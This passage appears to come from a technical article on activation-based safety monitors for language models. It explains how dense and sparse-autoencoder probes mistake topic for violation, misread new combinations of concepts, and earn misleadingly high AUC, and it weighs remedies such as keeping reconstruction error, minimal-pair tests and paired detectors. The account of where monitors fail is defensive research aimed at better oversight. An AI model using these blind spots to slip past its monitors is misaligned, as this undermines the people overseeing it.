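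Suppose that 1,000 out of a million messages discuss dangerous mixtures, and 10 of those recommend one. A perfect topic detector flags all 1,000. It catches every violation and has a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, but 99% of its alarms are false. Its AUC is still 0.9995, because the 990 harmless messages about mixtures are a small part of the total. So a detector can have a near-perfect AUC even if it cannot tell a recommendation from a warning at all. The fidelity scores of replacement models have the same weakness.

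### Dense probes and new combinations

A dense probe receives everything in the activation, but it can still use the information badly. Imagine a model that represents three concepts in two dimensions:

- forbidden: (1, 0)
- file sharing: (0, 1)
- urgency: (−0.8, −0.6)

The training data contain forbidden file sharing, represented as (1, 1), and urgent file sharing that is allowed, represented as (−0.8, 0.4). A simple probe for "forbidden" points from the allowed example to the forbidden one, in the direction (1.8, 0.6). The forbidden example scores 2.4 on this probe and the allowed one scores −1.2, so its threshold is halfway between them, at 0.6.

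Next comes an urgent request for something other than file sharing, which is also forbidden. Its activation is (1, 0) + (−0.8, −0.6) = (0.2, −0.6), and its score is

1.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0

That is below the threshold, so the probe treats the request as allowed. The probe was trained on all three concepts, but never on "forbidden" and "urgency" together. A different line would have classified all three cases correctly, but the training data provided no basis for choosing it.

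Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that such failures follow from superposition. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, it may be impossible for any linear probe to detect a concept correctly in every combination of concepts. They estimate that linear probes need about 20,000 dimensions to read 100 active concepts out of a million, more than the roughly 4,000 in a typical model. A method that searches for the few concepts that best explain each activation needs only about 920.

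In the example, such a search succeeds. If no concept can have a negative strength and at most two are active, only "forbidden" plus "urgency" can produce (0.2, −0.6). But the search requires the three directions. In experiments on artificial data with up to 500 concepts, linear probes were right 83% of the time on new combinations. A search was right 92% of the time with a dictionary learned by an older method and about 97% with the true dictionary. Running the same search on an SAE's dictionary gave little improvement, because many of its directions were wrong.

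On real activations, the search had only a tiny advantage. Averaged over eight tasks in Gemma-2-2B, it was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.6% for dense probes and 94.6% for SAE probes. The tasks come from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that two of SAEBench's other measures were unreliable and the rest were noisier than researchers had assumed. The tasks also didn't hold any combinations of concepts out of training. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark does this for concepts in ordinary language, so the size of the problem there is unknown. It does seem to occur, since truth probes trained only on affirmative sentences reverse their answers on sentences with "not".

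### Partial remedies

One remedy is to give the monitor the reconstruction error along with the features. A dense probe's score then splits exactly into two parts:

**w**·**x** = **w**·**x̂** + **w**·**e**

When the reconstruction keeps a quarter of the negation in "Never mix these chemicals", it contributes 3.75 and the error contributes −3.75. The total is 0, so the monitor correctly raises no alarm. The split also shows that reading the features alone would give the wrong answer.

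Work on images supports keeping the reconstruction error. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) adjusts the strengths of SAE features to improve a detector but leaves the error unchanged, because it may contain signs of defects that did not appear in the calibration images. However, the error has no readable labels, so a monitor that depends on it loses some of the benefit of using features.

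Further training can turn part of the error into features. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second SAE on the first one's errors in a particular subject area, then adds their reconstructions together. *SAFER* (2025) trains an SAE on general text and then on a smaller set of safety data, which makes sense if the rarity account is right. However, in the DeepMind results, adding the monitor's own training prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so further training may not always help.

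A tester could check whether any of this helps by using minimal pairs and counting those in which only the dangerous member triggers an alarm. A topic detector scores zero on this test regardless of its AUC.

Pairs like these could also improve training. When violations are rare, a developer may have only a handful of real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with between 1 and 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the share of positives caught at a 1% false alarm rate by about 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. Harmless sentences such as "Never mix these chemicals" are easy to write in large numbers and would make a probe less likely to rely on the topic, though Tyagi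 and Heimersheim didn't test such negatives.

Developers can also use a dense probe to decide whether to raise an alarm and SAE features to explain it afterwards, as Rahman proposes. In 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten strongest features had a safety-related label. But a label such as "dangerous chemicals" would fit all three messages about mixing, so it would show a message's topic but not why the message is a violation.

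Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each catches 90% of violations and has a 5% false alarm rate. Both will flag 81% of violations, and the false alarm rate will fall to 0.25%. If 1 message in 1,000 is a violation, precision rises from about 2% to about 24%. But detectors that read the same activations and learn from the same examples are unlikely to be independent. If both rely on the topic, both will flag "Never mix these chemicals", and requiring them to agree won't prevent that false alarm.
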